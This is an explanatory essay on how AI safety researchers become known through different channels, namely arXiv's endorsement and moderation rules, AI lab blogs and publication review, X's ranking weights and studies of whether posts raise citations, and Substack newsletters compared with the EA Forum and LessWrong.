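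So safety research did reach the venues Krueger had in mind, but most of it came from people he wasn't addressing. In 2019, 5 of the 9 conference papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the study tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The 2019 sample is small, and the list of organisations will miss some forum readers who work at universities. Even so, most researchers who publish on safety now seem to come from outside the circle that grew up around LessWrong. They would have posted their work on arXiv without any persuading. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted AI papers on arXiv from 2021 to 2025 by their authors' employers, and found that universities also account for most of the recent growth in AI preprints generally.

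The conference counts leave out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and preprints that were never presented at a conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that these are a large part of safety work. They probably make up an even larger share of independent researchers' work, so the 16% may understate how much the older community produces.

### arXiv's own gates

Researchers who post on arXiv don't depend on forum votes, but their papers must pass moderation, and a first submission to a subject area usually requires endorsement from an established author in it. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area over roughly the past five years. arXiv asks them to know the applicant or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check that the work is correct.

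Until January 2026, new arXiv authors normally didn't need an endorsement if they had an email address at a recognised university or research institute. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that arXiv now asks them for one even if they have such an address. In mathematics, authors may still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a coauthor submitted, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page.

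The change took an advantage away from students and new academics. Independent safety researchers never had it, but they now compete with many more people for endorsers' attention. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, gets many endorsement requests, and more since generative AI became common. He has written a three-step procedure for handling them, and the first step is a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity. Knowing someone still helps. In the 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a researcher offered to help other users with endorsements, so a writer with no university affiliation could use a good reputation on the forum to get access to arXiv.

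Volunteer moderators then decide whether to accept the paper. They can reject work that lacks originality or significance, even if a journal has accepted it. Authors can appeal, and most appeals take no more than two weeks. But *Appealing a moderation decision*, arXiv's guide to the process, warns that authors will get no detailed feedback and that a denied appeal is final. Byrnes had to guess whether arXiv had rejected his series for its layout, its casual tone or its subject. LessWrong's moderators are more open, since they keep a public page of rejected posts.

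One forum user claimed that arXiv's moderators "especially hate" independent researchers without a PhD. Manheim had posted without an affiliation and, as far as he remembered, without mentioning a PhD, and had no trouble. arXiv had even accepted a paper of his that he later called poorly researched garbage. These two experiences are not enough to establish whether moderators are biased, and outsiders cannot check because arXiv does not explain its decisions.

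A rule from October 2025 matters more for the kind of writing common on the forums. arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that computer science review articles (surveys of other people's work) and position papers (arguments for a view) must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, and that authors would have to supply proof of acceptance. arXiv had never formally listed either as an accepted type, but moderators had often let them in.

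Much of the writing that built reputations in alignment consists of arguments about what advanced AI might do and which research would help. In 2022, forum users could advise each other to post conceptual work in arXiv's section on computers and society. That section is part of computer science, where arXiv now requires position papers to pass peer review first. The editors of the new alignment journal will waive its preprint requirement for paper types that repositories refuse, but they also plan to reject position essays without review unless these make a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The forum may again be the quickest place to publish an argument that comes without a new result.

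arXiv's other recent rules are aimed at volume. Submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the latest figure as 40,363 for September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. In computer science, Gault reports, submissions grew sixfold over the same two years. Much of the increase consists of thin papers that AI tools make easy to produce.

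In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. According to CERN Courier, a physics magazine, the evidence must be incontrovertible, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Since 1 October arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. An astrophysicist noted on the blog telescoper (2026) that the limit applies to the submitter, not every author, and predicted that large collaborations would take turns. The limit did not reduce the total in its first month, October, when there were 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

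Few safety researchers write more than two papers a month, so delays probably trouble them more than the limit does. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said good papers could wait days or weeks while moderators dealt with bad ones. A wait of several weeks removes much of a preprint's advantage over a conference paper, especially if it is about a model that a company may soon replace.

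### Laboratory blogs and executives' essays

Researchers at the large AI companies can avoid both voters and moderators by publishing on their own blogs. DeepMind's safety researchers have run a blog on Medium since 2018, and they also post summaries of their work on the Alignment Forum. Anthropic's interpretability team started Transformer Circuits, a site for long illustrated articles, in 2021. The company's alignment researchers opened a separate blog in late 2024 for research notes and early findings that did not justify a full paper. OpenAI's alignment team started a similar blog in late 2025.

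Laboratory blogs are useful for results that are too small for a conference and too technical for a press release. They can also carry interactive figures, which a PDF can't. Their greatest advantage is the laboratory's name. People who follow AI closely will read a note from Anthropic about Claude because Anthropic built Claude and can run experiments on it that nobody else can. A junior employee listed as the first author gets an audience that an independent researcher with the same idea would need years to build.

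Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company if they want to work on the most advanced models. According to the article, access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. But the belief still affects reputations because it leads readers to assume that company researchers know things others don't.

Companies are also selective about the subjects they publish on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared the safety papers of companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and gave little attention to policy and governance or to the risks that appear once a product is in use. Company blogs may cover a different mix of subjects, but a researcher who wants to become known for studying harm from deployed products would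 probably do better elsewhere.

Executives can reach readers even more directly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publishes long essays on his own website. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, he proposed laws for the leading AI companies, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. People read Amodei because of his position, whereas an unknown writer with the same proposal would have needed upvotes, a moderator's approval or a well-placed friend to get it noticed. His essays can change what people think of his judgement, but they do little to make him better known.

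### Who decides what leaves the company

Company researchers who reach this audience give up some control over what they publish. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022, as the companies turned research into commercial products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but suspected that this would be harder now.

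A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, described publication review there as an "enormous apparatus". Policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was sound. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

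This evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed sources at one company, and the article doesn't say when they worked there. But it is plausible, since most large companies review what their staff publish. The former employee's most worrying point was that review influences which projects people begin. Researchers who expect a refusal may never run the experiment. Readers can't discover this from the company's blog, however candid its posts are, because there is no rejected paper to find. It also distorts reputations within the field, since a researcher who avoids awkward subjects may publish more than a colleague who pursues them.

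Outside evaluators can publish some of what staff can't, on terms they agree with each company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information or ask for a delay in publication.

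Under these terms, neither company can simply bury a report, which differs from the internal review that the former employee described. But the agreed scope limits which questions OpenAI's evaluators can ask, and a request for delay is hard to refuse when the company also controls future access. The evaluators have a strong reason to resist, because their standing depends on readers believing that they would publish bad news. They also gain from the arrangement, because METR's staff can now describe the inside of a leading AI company from direct observation, which an outsider could not have done through karma or citations.

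## How does posting on X make a safety researcher known?

More than 40,000 papers can arrive at arXiv in a month, so few preprints get read without help, which in AI often comes from posts on X. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at big conferences if their standing depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get."

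### From preprint to thread

Authors usually announce a paper with a thread, a series of linked posts that starts with the main result, then covers the method and includes a chart or two and a link to the preprint. Some followers repost the thread or quote it with a comment, and the authors answer questions in the replies. If an account with many followers shares the paper, people who have never heard of the authors may see it the same day.

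Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for people with large audiences on X who regularly shared new machine-learning preprints and did not mainly promote themselves. They found only two, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. Half of the papers appeared in their feeds within 24 hours of reaching arXiv. AK averaged more than five papers a day, so AK can't have studied most of them closely. Safety papers also had to compete with all other machine-learning papers for a place in those feeds.

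### What X's ranking rewards

Most people read X through For You, the default feed. According to *x-algorithm* (2026), xAI's description of the code, the feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers and ranks them all with a model based on Grok, xAI's chatbot. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to publish the code and update it every four weeks. The August release included the ranking weights.

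For each post, the model estimates the probability that one particular user will take each of about sixty actions, such as liking it or blocking its author. X multiplies each probability *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

A Russian news report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), gives these weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) has the same figures for the first five rows.

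| What the user might do | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Copy the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote or send it by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Open a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, explains that the weights apply to what X expects a user to do, not to what other users have already done. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all.

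Suppose X is deciding whether to show a thread on a new interpretability method to two people who don't follow its author. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Predicted action | Specialist | General reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like | 5% | 2% |
| Reply | 1% | 0.2% |
| Copy the link | 1% | 0.1% |
| Follow the author | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Choose "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| **Score** | **0.252** | **−0.302** |

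About two thirds of the specialist's positive points come from a 1% chance that they will copy the link. For the general reader, a 0.8% chance of boredom outweighs everything else and makes the score negative, so the thread ranks below every post with a positive score. Technical work can therefore reach specialists on X without pleasing everyone, provided the model identifies the specialists correctly.

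X's For You feed is different for every user, unlike LessWrong's old frontpage. Authors on X can see how many people liked a thread, but they can't assume their colleagues saw it.

X adds up a post's points, then multiplies the total by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it. It applies the same discount to replies and reposts, even from accounts the user follows. Later posts in a thread count as replies to the first, so a thread depends mostly on its first post to attract readers. A large account probably helps a researcher more by writing its own post about a paper than by reposting the researcher's. Posting often also lowers scores, because a second post by the same author in a user's feed keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps about 44%.

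X boosts some new posts from smaller accounts. In August, it could lift a new post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to about 16th place in a user's feed. Mick read the early December code with Claude's help and found that the limit was now 50,000 followers, which probably covers most safety researchers (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The boost lasts for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and early likes help determine which posts get it.

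But advice about the weights goes out of date quickly. By December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. X had also begun checking for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its documentation described removing the points those posts would otherwise earn. Mick could not confirm that X had turned on this penalty.

Outsiders also can't verify that X runs the code it publishes, as several readers pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered an earlier 2026 release less transparent than it looked. Older code had visibly favored Musk's posts. If the new model had learned a similar preference, it would change the predicted probabilities but not the weights. The table is good evidence of what X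 wants to encourage, but authors can't use it to predict how far a thread will spread.

### Links to papers and newsletters

For years many users put links in a reply under their main post because they believed X hid posts with links to other sites. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Mark Zuckerberg that he did not need to do this "anymore", and Musk added that X had not penalised links for over a year. *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports this exchange and an earlier statement by Musk that a link with little context would still spread poorly, but one with a good description or image would do better.

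The published weights are consistent with this. A predicted click on an outside link adds to a post's score, but with only a hundredth of the weight of copying the post's own link. Someone who pastes the thread into a colleague's chat therefore does much more for it than someone who leaves X to spend an hour with the preprint. A summary that makes sense by itself should spread further than a title and a link, even though only the link leads to the evidence.

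X could easily become a worse place to announce papers. The December code contains a disabled rule that would apply a 70% cut to strangers' posts if they attract far more link clicks than usual or more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. Mick reports that X calls this pattern "negativity", but it might also fit a paper announcement that people find more useful than likeable.

In April 2023, Substack announced Notes, a feed of short posts that competed directly with Twitter. Within days, Twitter stopped people from liking, replying to or reposting many tweets with Substack links. It soon lifted the restrictions, but writers who depended on Twitter for new subscribers had learned that its owner could suddenly cut off that source.

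### Mapping the AI discussion

A follower count doesn't show whether the followers are researchers, investors or people who enjoy arguments. In 2025 Matt Brooks, a software entrepreneur on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning, tried to find the accounts that people who discuss AI pay attention to.

Brooks began with about 50 accounts that he considered firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He then used data on who followed whom to add more accounts and give each an authority score, similar to PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results. A follow from a high-scoring account counts for more than one from an obscure account, so a researcher with 5,000 followers can outrank someone with 100,000 if the 5,000 include high-scoring accounts.

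An AI model read up to 1,000 recent posts from each account to check that its owner wrote about AI. Brooks ranked organisations separately and left out anyone with more than 300,000 followers. For the top 740 or so accounts, he collected about 400,000 posts, all posted after 1 March 2023. He then had AI summarise each person's views and used the summaries to sort people into five groups.

The "pragmatic safety establishment" expects very powerful AI within five to ten years and believes good engineering and institutions can control the risks. The "high P(doom)ers" think superintelligence would kill everyone by default and want an international halt. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) The "frontier capability maximizers" want to build more powerful systems quickly and solve safety problems along the way. The "open source democratizers" fear a few companies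 controlling AI. The "paradigm skeptics" doubt that today's methods lead to general intelligence and worry more about present harms.

The authority score reflects reputation better than a follower count does, since it depends on the judgement of people in the field. It is still only a rough guide, because people also follow rivals, employers and anyone who posts news first. The map shows that a safety researcher on X shares a network with people who reject the field's main assumptions, which is much less true on the Alignment Forum.

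The choice of starting accounts could have influenced the whole ranking. If most of the first 50 belonged to safety researchers in California, a respected academic in Beijing or Paris would probably score low simply because few of those 50 followed anyone nearby. Running the method again from 50 different accounts would show how much this matters. The five groups are also uncertain, since they depend on an AI model's summaries and on how finely Brooks chose to divide people.

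Brooks set the cap because very popular accounts add little information about a specialist network. That makes sense for finding specialists, but it excludes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others who could quickly make an unknown researcher famous. The map therefore can't show how a paper reaches a wide audience. It also can't show whether people moved to X from the forums, because there is no earlier map to compare it with.

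### Do posts on X lead to citations?

Weissburg and colleagues tested whether AK and Komatsuzaki's sharing of papers led to scholarly recognition. They matched each shared paper with one that neither had shared, from the same year and the same conference or journal, and with a similar topic, number of authors and existing author citations. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

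These gaps are large, but AK and Komatsuzaki presumably chose papers that would interest people, and interesting papers get cited anyway. This selection problem affects every study that simply compares popular papers with unpopular ones. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, which covered 1,599 papers from twenty journals, found that papers with more tweets also had more citations, but the number of followers those tweets could reach made no significant difference. If exposure were causing the citations, reach should have mattered. More likely, people tweet about good or useful papers and cite them for the same reasons.

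The machine-learning study went further than most to deal with this. Its authors compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They also used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{shared}} - Y_{\text{control}}) - (N_{\text{shared}} - N_{\text{control}})$$

Here *Y* is the proportion of papers with many citations and *N* is the proportion with high review scores. In principle, a post on X can't change a review score, so any gap in *N* must come from the papers themselves. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations. If they had also been 4 points more likely to have above-average reviews (an invented figure), the corrected effect would be 15 points. The real corrections shrank the effects,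 but every effect stayed above zero.

The method assumes that whatever attracts citations also impresses reviewers to the same degree. That seems doubtful in AI, where a famous lab's name or free software can bring a paper hundreds of citations without impressing reviewers. The matching also didn't require unshared papers to have preprints. Every shared paper had one, so some shared papers may have had longer to collect citations. The gap was larger for Komatsuzaki, who shared far fewer papers than AK, as we would expect if he was choosier. But AK also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, so double exposure could also explain the larger gap.

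A randomised trial avoids the selection problem because the papers that get a post are chosen at random. The best-known positive result comes from a 2021 report by Jessica Luc and colleagues, in which a network of surgeons tweeted half of 112 papers on heart and chest surgery. After a year, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations and the others 0.7.

Later trials did not find the same benefit. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) had an unusually good chance of finding one, because the researchers were biologists with large followings. Ten times for each of 11 journals, they took five papers published in the same month, tweeted one chosen at random, and kept the other four as controls. Two smaller trials, one of them in neurosurgery, tested promotion for medical papers.

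| Trial | Papers | Citations, tweeted and not tweeted |
|---|---:|---|
| Luc and colleagues | 112 | Average gain of 3.1 and 0.7 after one year |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | 7% to 12% more for tweeted papers after three years, not significant |
| *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* | 177 | Average of 5.35 and 7.09 after two years, not significant |
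| *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* | 162 | Median of 1 and 1 after about one year, not significant |

The neurosurgery trial is weak evidence about X because one post from the journal's own account produced no detectable increase in visits or downloads. There was little extra attention to turn into citations. The biologists' tweets immediately raised downloads to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the untweeted papers, yet after three years the difference in citations was small enough to be chance. That result doesn't rule out a modest increase in citations, but it is hard to reconcile with a doubling.

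AI may be different. Weissburg and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers use X much more than people in other fields and need to find new work faster. A biologist who misses a tweet may find the paper in a journal search a year later, but by then an AI paper might be out of date. I would still treat the gap between 24 and 14 as closer to an upper limit on a post's effect than to an estimate of it. AK could settle much of this by choosing 200 suitable papers and posting a random half.

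None of these studies examined safety papers specifically, and citations don't measure everything researchers want from X. A thread might lead to a job interview or a call from a journalist without adding any citations, and no randomised study has tested for those effects.

### The case against X, and the reply

On LessWrong, one user strongly advised people not to use X. The user thought its rapid feedback trained people to seek approval and made their thoughts more like tweets, which are short, vague and preoccupied with status and conflict. They thought this was especially damaging for alignment researchers, whose work depends on clear thinking. Another user went to X to read people they respected, but often found them debating uninteresting positions with people who argued poorly. In late 2022, the journalist Ezra Klein similarly complained that the platform reduces everyone's ideas to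 "bumper sticker bluntness."

These are personal impressions, and none of the critics measured anyone's thinking before and after joining X. But some of their worry is consistent with how X ranks posts. In the August code, X gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like, whether the reply is a careful correction or an angry dismissal. X keeps posts it labels as insults out of strangers' feeds, but a misleading claim can provoke many polite replies.

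X reaches people who never open a forum. In an early EA Forum post, one writer favoured Twitter because it had readers and writers outside effective altruism, but conceded that it was addictive, favoured emotional and political content, and brought less criticism from other effective altruists. Another LessWrong post is of limited use to a safety researcher who wants to persuade engineers at AI companies or hear from the sceptics on Brooks's map. One EA Forum user cited economists on Twitter as proof that an academic community could keep its discussions there constructive.

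Someone in the LessWrong exchange suggested a compromise of thinking and writing elsewhere and using X only to distribute the result. The critic agreed that this was less harmful because it avoided the rapid back-and-forth. But X rewards the back-and-forth. When two people follow each other, the August code raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts. A researcher who posts a link and logs off will probably think more clearly but reach fewer people. I think that is a good trade for anyone whose main job is research, but a worse one for people in advocacy or policy.

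Bluesky, a similar network that many people joined after leaving Twitter for political reasons, lets users choose or build their own ranking systems. That removes one objection to X, but posts there are just as short. Its discussion of AI also seems much less varied. A colleague of Brooks collected about 500,000 Bluesky posts and struggled to find any that clearly described AI as a force for good. The exact proportions are uncertain, because a reader noticed that the text and the chart gave different figures for "very negative" claims. The colleague chose Bluesky to study people outside the AI safety community, while Brooks looked for the community itself on X.

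## What do Substack newsletters give a writer that a forum does not?

A Substack newsletter goes by email to everyone who signed up for it, while a researcher's followers on X may never see a post because X's ranking model determines what they are shown. In *Migrating to Substack* (2025), a blogger who covers neuroscience and AI gave email delivery as a reason for leaving WordPress after 15 years. The blogger added that social media sites had started playing down links, which made it harder to keep an audience.

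### How a newsletter finds and keeps readers

A newsletter emails each issue to all its subscribers, while a new forum post sinks down the frontpage unless it gets votes within hours. If half of a newsletter's 5,000 subscribers open the email, roughly the rate for LessWrong's curated posts, even a weak issue reaches about 2,500 people. Forum writers with a good record have an advantage too, since readers recognise their names, but each of their posts still needs votes to stay on the frontpage.

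Substack writers can take their subscriber lists with them if they leave. The technology newsletter Platformer moved to a rival service, Ghost, and Birchtree's *probably my last substack post for a while* argued that this would have been very unlikely if Substack had not let it take its list. Twitter's brief restrictions on Substack links in 2023 made it harder for writers to find new subscribers but didn't affect their existing lists. A forum user who leaves can copy their posts to another site, but can't take their karma or their readers' email addresses.

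New subscribers often come from other newsletters. Substack writers can publish a list of newsletters they recommend, which Substack shows to their readers. Jason Collins, for example, uses *Jason Collins blog* to recommend two newsletters that many people in AI safety read: Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase* and Scott Alexander's *Astral Codex Ten*. Unlike an anonymous forum vote, a recommendation shows who made it, so it can improve a writer's reputation as well as their visibility. Readers who trust Collins have some reason to trust the writers he recommends.

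How much Substack's network helps is disputed. Sean Highkin, a basketball writer quoted in *To maintain their independence, publishers are fleeing Substack*, gained subscribers quickly while Substack was featuring him, but not afterwards. Digiday found that some writers who left for other services stopped gaining subscribers, while others kept gaining them. The network probably matters most to little-known writers, who are also the least likely to be featured.

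Substack readers can like a post, but they can't vote it down. *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* (Pinsent, 2024) started a discussion in which one user complained that early downvotes often hid exploratory or unpolished posts before anyone had explained what was wrong with them. Another compared an early strong downvote to a motion to cut off debate, which most parliaments pass only with a large majority. The same user also thought quick downvotes were useful for dealing with really bad posts without moderators. A bad newsletter issue, by contrast, goes to every subscriber, and the writer finds out later when people unsubscribe.

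Writers can also charge for subscriptions, and Substack takes 10% of the revenue. Paid subscriptions across the site rose from 1 million in November 2021 to 5 million in March 2025, according to preipomedia's *The Numbers Don’t Show a Substack Collapse*.

Newsletter writers can judge a post by how many new readers it attracts, whereas forum karma mostly measures how much existing readers liked it. Max Read, a technology critic, ranked a year of posts from his newsletter, Read Max, by the number of new subscribers each had brought in. The top post, which brought in 682, was about the Zizians, a violent offshoot of the rationalist community. A careful reply to a colleague's technical argument could earn high karma on a forum but bring a newsletter few new subscribers.

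### Five newsletters

Mowshowitz writes mostly about AI and usually publishes five posts a week, one of them a very long summary of the week's news. He describes Substack as the main home of his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, but keeps a WordPress version running, and readers can comment on either. He also posts on LessWrong, where he is among the users with the most karma. All his posts are free and paying subscribers get nothing extra, but their money helps him justify the time he spends writing and could pay for an assistant. He often corrects posts after publishing them and warns that the website is more accurate than the email. Corrections on the website, like those on a forum, reach anyone who opens the post later but don't change emails already sent.

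Alexander, a psychiatrist, started Astral Codex Ten in January 2021 as the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. It covers much more than AI and has about 125,000 subscribers, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Meet the Meetups Czar*. Few of them pay, and a newsletter's income can fall for years while its audience grows. In *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024), Alexander reported that he was gaining about 20,000 free subscribers a year but had lost about 500 paying ones, or roughly 10%, which implies that around 5,000 people were paying. He thought the number of paying subscribers kept falling because he had asked Substack to remove the pop-ups that urge readers to subscribe. By *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), the losses seemed to be levelling off.

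Organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also send newsletters. Cheng (2026), who wrote *Moving on from the EA Forum* when she left her job running the forum, reported that CEA's EA Newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers for the first time in mid-2025, after its first sustained growth since 2022. That is about five times the number of people who logged in to the EA Forum that year. Many subscribers never open the email, but a researcher whose work appears in it may well reach more people than one whose post tops the forum's frontpage for a day. A CEA staff member writes the newsletter, so inclusion depends on an editor's judgement rather than votes.

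Transformer is a news outlet, and its reporters interview people who would never post on LessWrong. *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has mostly talked to itself. Its interviewees include a left-wing political organiser, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, and Anton Leicht, a commentator who thinks a badly run popular movement could make the field lose its credibility as a source of expertise. A researcher can become better known through Transformer by giving a reporter a good interview, without writing anything.

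Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, started the newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2022, according to ai.engineer's *AI Snake Oil*. They used it to criticise dubious and harmful uses of AI. In April 2025 they argued in an essay that AI is a transformative but normal technology, not an approaching superintelligence, and later that year they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They kept their subscribers when they changed the newsletter's focus. Under the old name, they reported over 61,000 subscribers on the sign-up page, and Narayanan's Princeton page, *Arvind Narayanan*, now lists a readership of over 90,000.

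Narayanan and Kapoor would have needed votes on LessWrong from many people who reject their main claim, but they have found allies on Substack. The newsletters they recommend, listed in Sidestack's *AI as Normal Technology*, include Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI, which has more than 270,000 free subscribers, and one by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A reader who starts with Narayanan and Kapoor will probably find different writers than one who starts with Collins.

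None of these examples shows that Substack can make an unknown safety researcher famous. Alexander already had a large readership when he joined, Mowshowitz had a following on LessWrong, and Narayanan was a professor at Princeton. CEA and Transformer had money for staff. A beginner with 30 subscribers would probably find more readers by posting on a forum.

### What writers say about the forum

In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (January 2025), Cheng asked users how to improve the site, and several explained why they rarely posted there. Evan Fields sometimes wrote about related subjects on his own blog but felt these pieces fell below the forum's unspoken standard, since typical posts were long and full of citations. He was especially reluctant to post while he had little karma. Aaron Bergman also found the high standards a major deterrent, although he wasn't sure lower ones would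 be better. titotal, a regular contributor, felt pressure "to act like a robot" because readers often downvoted attempts at humour or informality.

Ebenezer Dukakis thought forum voting encouraged dull writing. In his view, writers gained karma by spending ten pages defending something obvious, not half a page introducing a revolutionary idea. Jeff Kaufman thought unusual ideas did get attention if their authors had done the work of explaining them, and that it was fair to expect this from anyone who wanted other people's time. Both may be right about different posts. But a newsletter writer can publish the half page anyway, and people who subscribed because they like the writer will probably read it.

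Watching forum votes come in can also be unpleasant. In the 2024 discussion, JJ Hepburn said he found every post stressful, wasted time checking its karma, and felt each downvote far more than each upvote. He thought he had to do ten times as much work as a draft's main point needed in order to head off objections, so he left many drafts unfinished. AndrewDoris, who had started a Substack about six months before Cheng's discussion, called a rising subscriber count "an even more flattering dopamine boost than EA forum karma". Unlike a post's karma, which can fall in public, a subscriber count usually rises, and only the writer sees exactly who has left.

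These comments are better evidence of why people hesitate to post on the forum than of why anyone left it, because they all come from people who were still reading the site and replying. Fields didn't say that he wrote his blog because of the forum's standards, and most of what Doris published had nothing to do with effective altruism. Nobody appears to have surveyed writers who moved from the forum to Substack.

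Some users wanted to keep the forum intimidating. Joanna Michalska was nervous about writing there herself, but she had watched several online groups become more casual until their most serious members left. She thought effective altruists already had plenty of relaxed places to talk. In *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (Tremlett and Cheng, 2026), Clara Torres Latorre at first asked for more unserious posts to make newcomers feel welcome. She later withdrew the request because so much poor AI-generated writing was appearing, though she still thought posting was scarier than it should be.

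The forum's strongest advantage over Substack is probably its comments. In the April 2026 discussion that Birnbaum began, both Toby Tremlett and Marcus Abramovitch thought they were better than Substack's. Tremlett works for the forum and has an interest in saying so, but their view is plausible because forum readers can vote the best replies to the top and the worst out of sight, and many of them know the subject. Another user, geoffrey, valued the chance that a leading expert would answer one of his half-formed comments, and said people sometimes recognised him in real life from what he had written on the forum. Commenting there can therefore make someone known without a full post, whereas a comment on someone else's newsletter mostly reaches that writer's audience.

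A forum post can also reach decision-makers. Will Howard, one of the forum's developers, pointed out in 2024 that GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had changed its cost-effectiveness calculations partly because of a post there. A newsletter could have the same effect, but its author would need decision-makers among the subscribers.

### Crossposting

Doris expected Substack to help the forum. He thought newsletter writers would be more eager than before to crosspost relevant pieces there, because they need new subscribers and the forum is full of interested readers. He said he would now put more effort into an essay for committed effective altruists than he would have a year earlier, because it might also bring readers to his Substack. But he hadn't yet crossposted anything, because his two relevant essays seemed too introductory and he felt awkward promoting himself on a site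 devoted to altruism.

Cheng couldn't tell whether newsletters helped or harmed the forum overall. She knew of authors who got more engagement on the forum than on Substack, and her team crossposted for some of them. Tremlett said that when a team member noticed a good post on Substack or Twitter, they would ask the author for permission to crosspost it. The team had done this with Lewis Bollard's newsletter on farm animal welfare, Lauren Gilbert's blog, and an essay from Oliver Kim's blog Global Developments. Tremlett had worried that the forum would gain good articles but lose good conversations, because visiting authors might ignore the comments. They replied more than he had expected, and good discussions often started even when they didn't.

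The team still copied posts only occasionally in 2025, but one of them was among the year's "top 10 most valuable". When a user suggested importing relevant blogs in bulk, Tremlett said the team should copy only what authors had agreed to, and that attempts to automate this had not worked well. He advised anyone who wanted to add a large collection to keep it off the frontpage. None of the three writers he gave as examples is known mainly for AI safety, so the team's success with them may not carry over to that field.

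Crossposting makes it hard to say who has left a forum. Mowshowitz publishes first on Substack and then crossposts to LessWrong, where readers can vote and comment without visiting his newsletter. A count of forum authors who now publish mainly elsewhere would include him, although all his writing still appears on LessWrong. Karma also matters less to him than to a writer who posts only on the forum. If LessWrong users vote an essay down, his subscribers have already received it by email, and he loses only the extra readers he might have found on the site.

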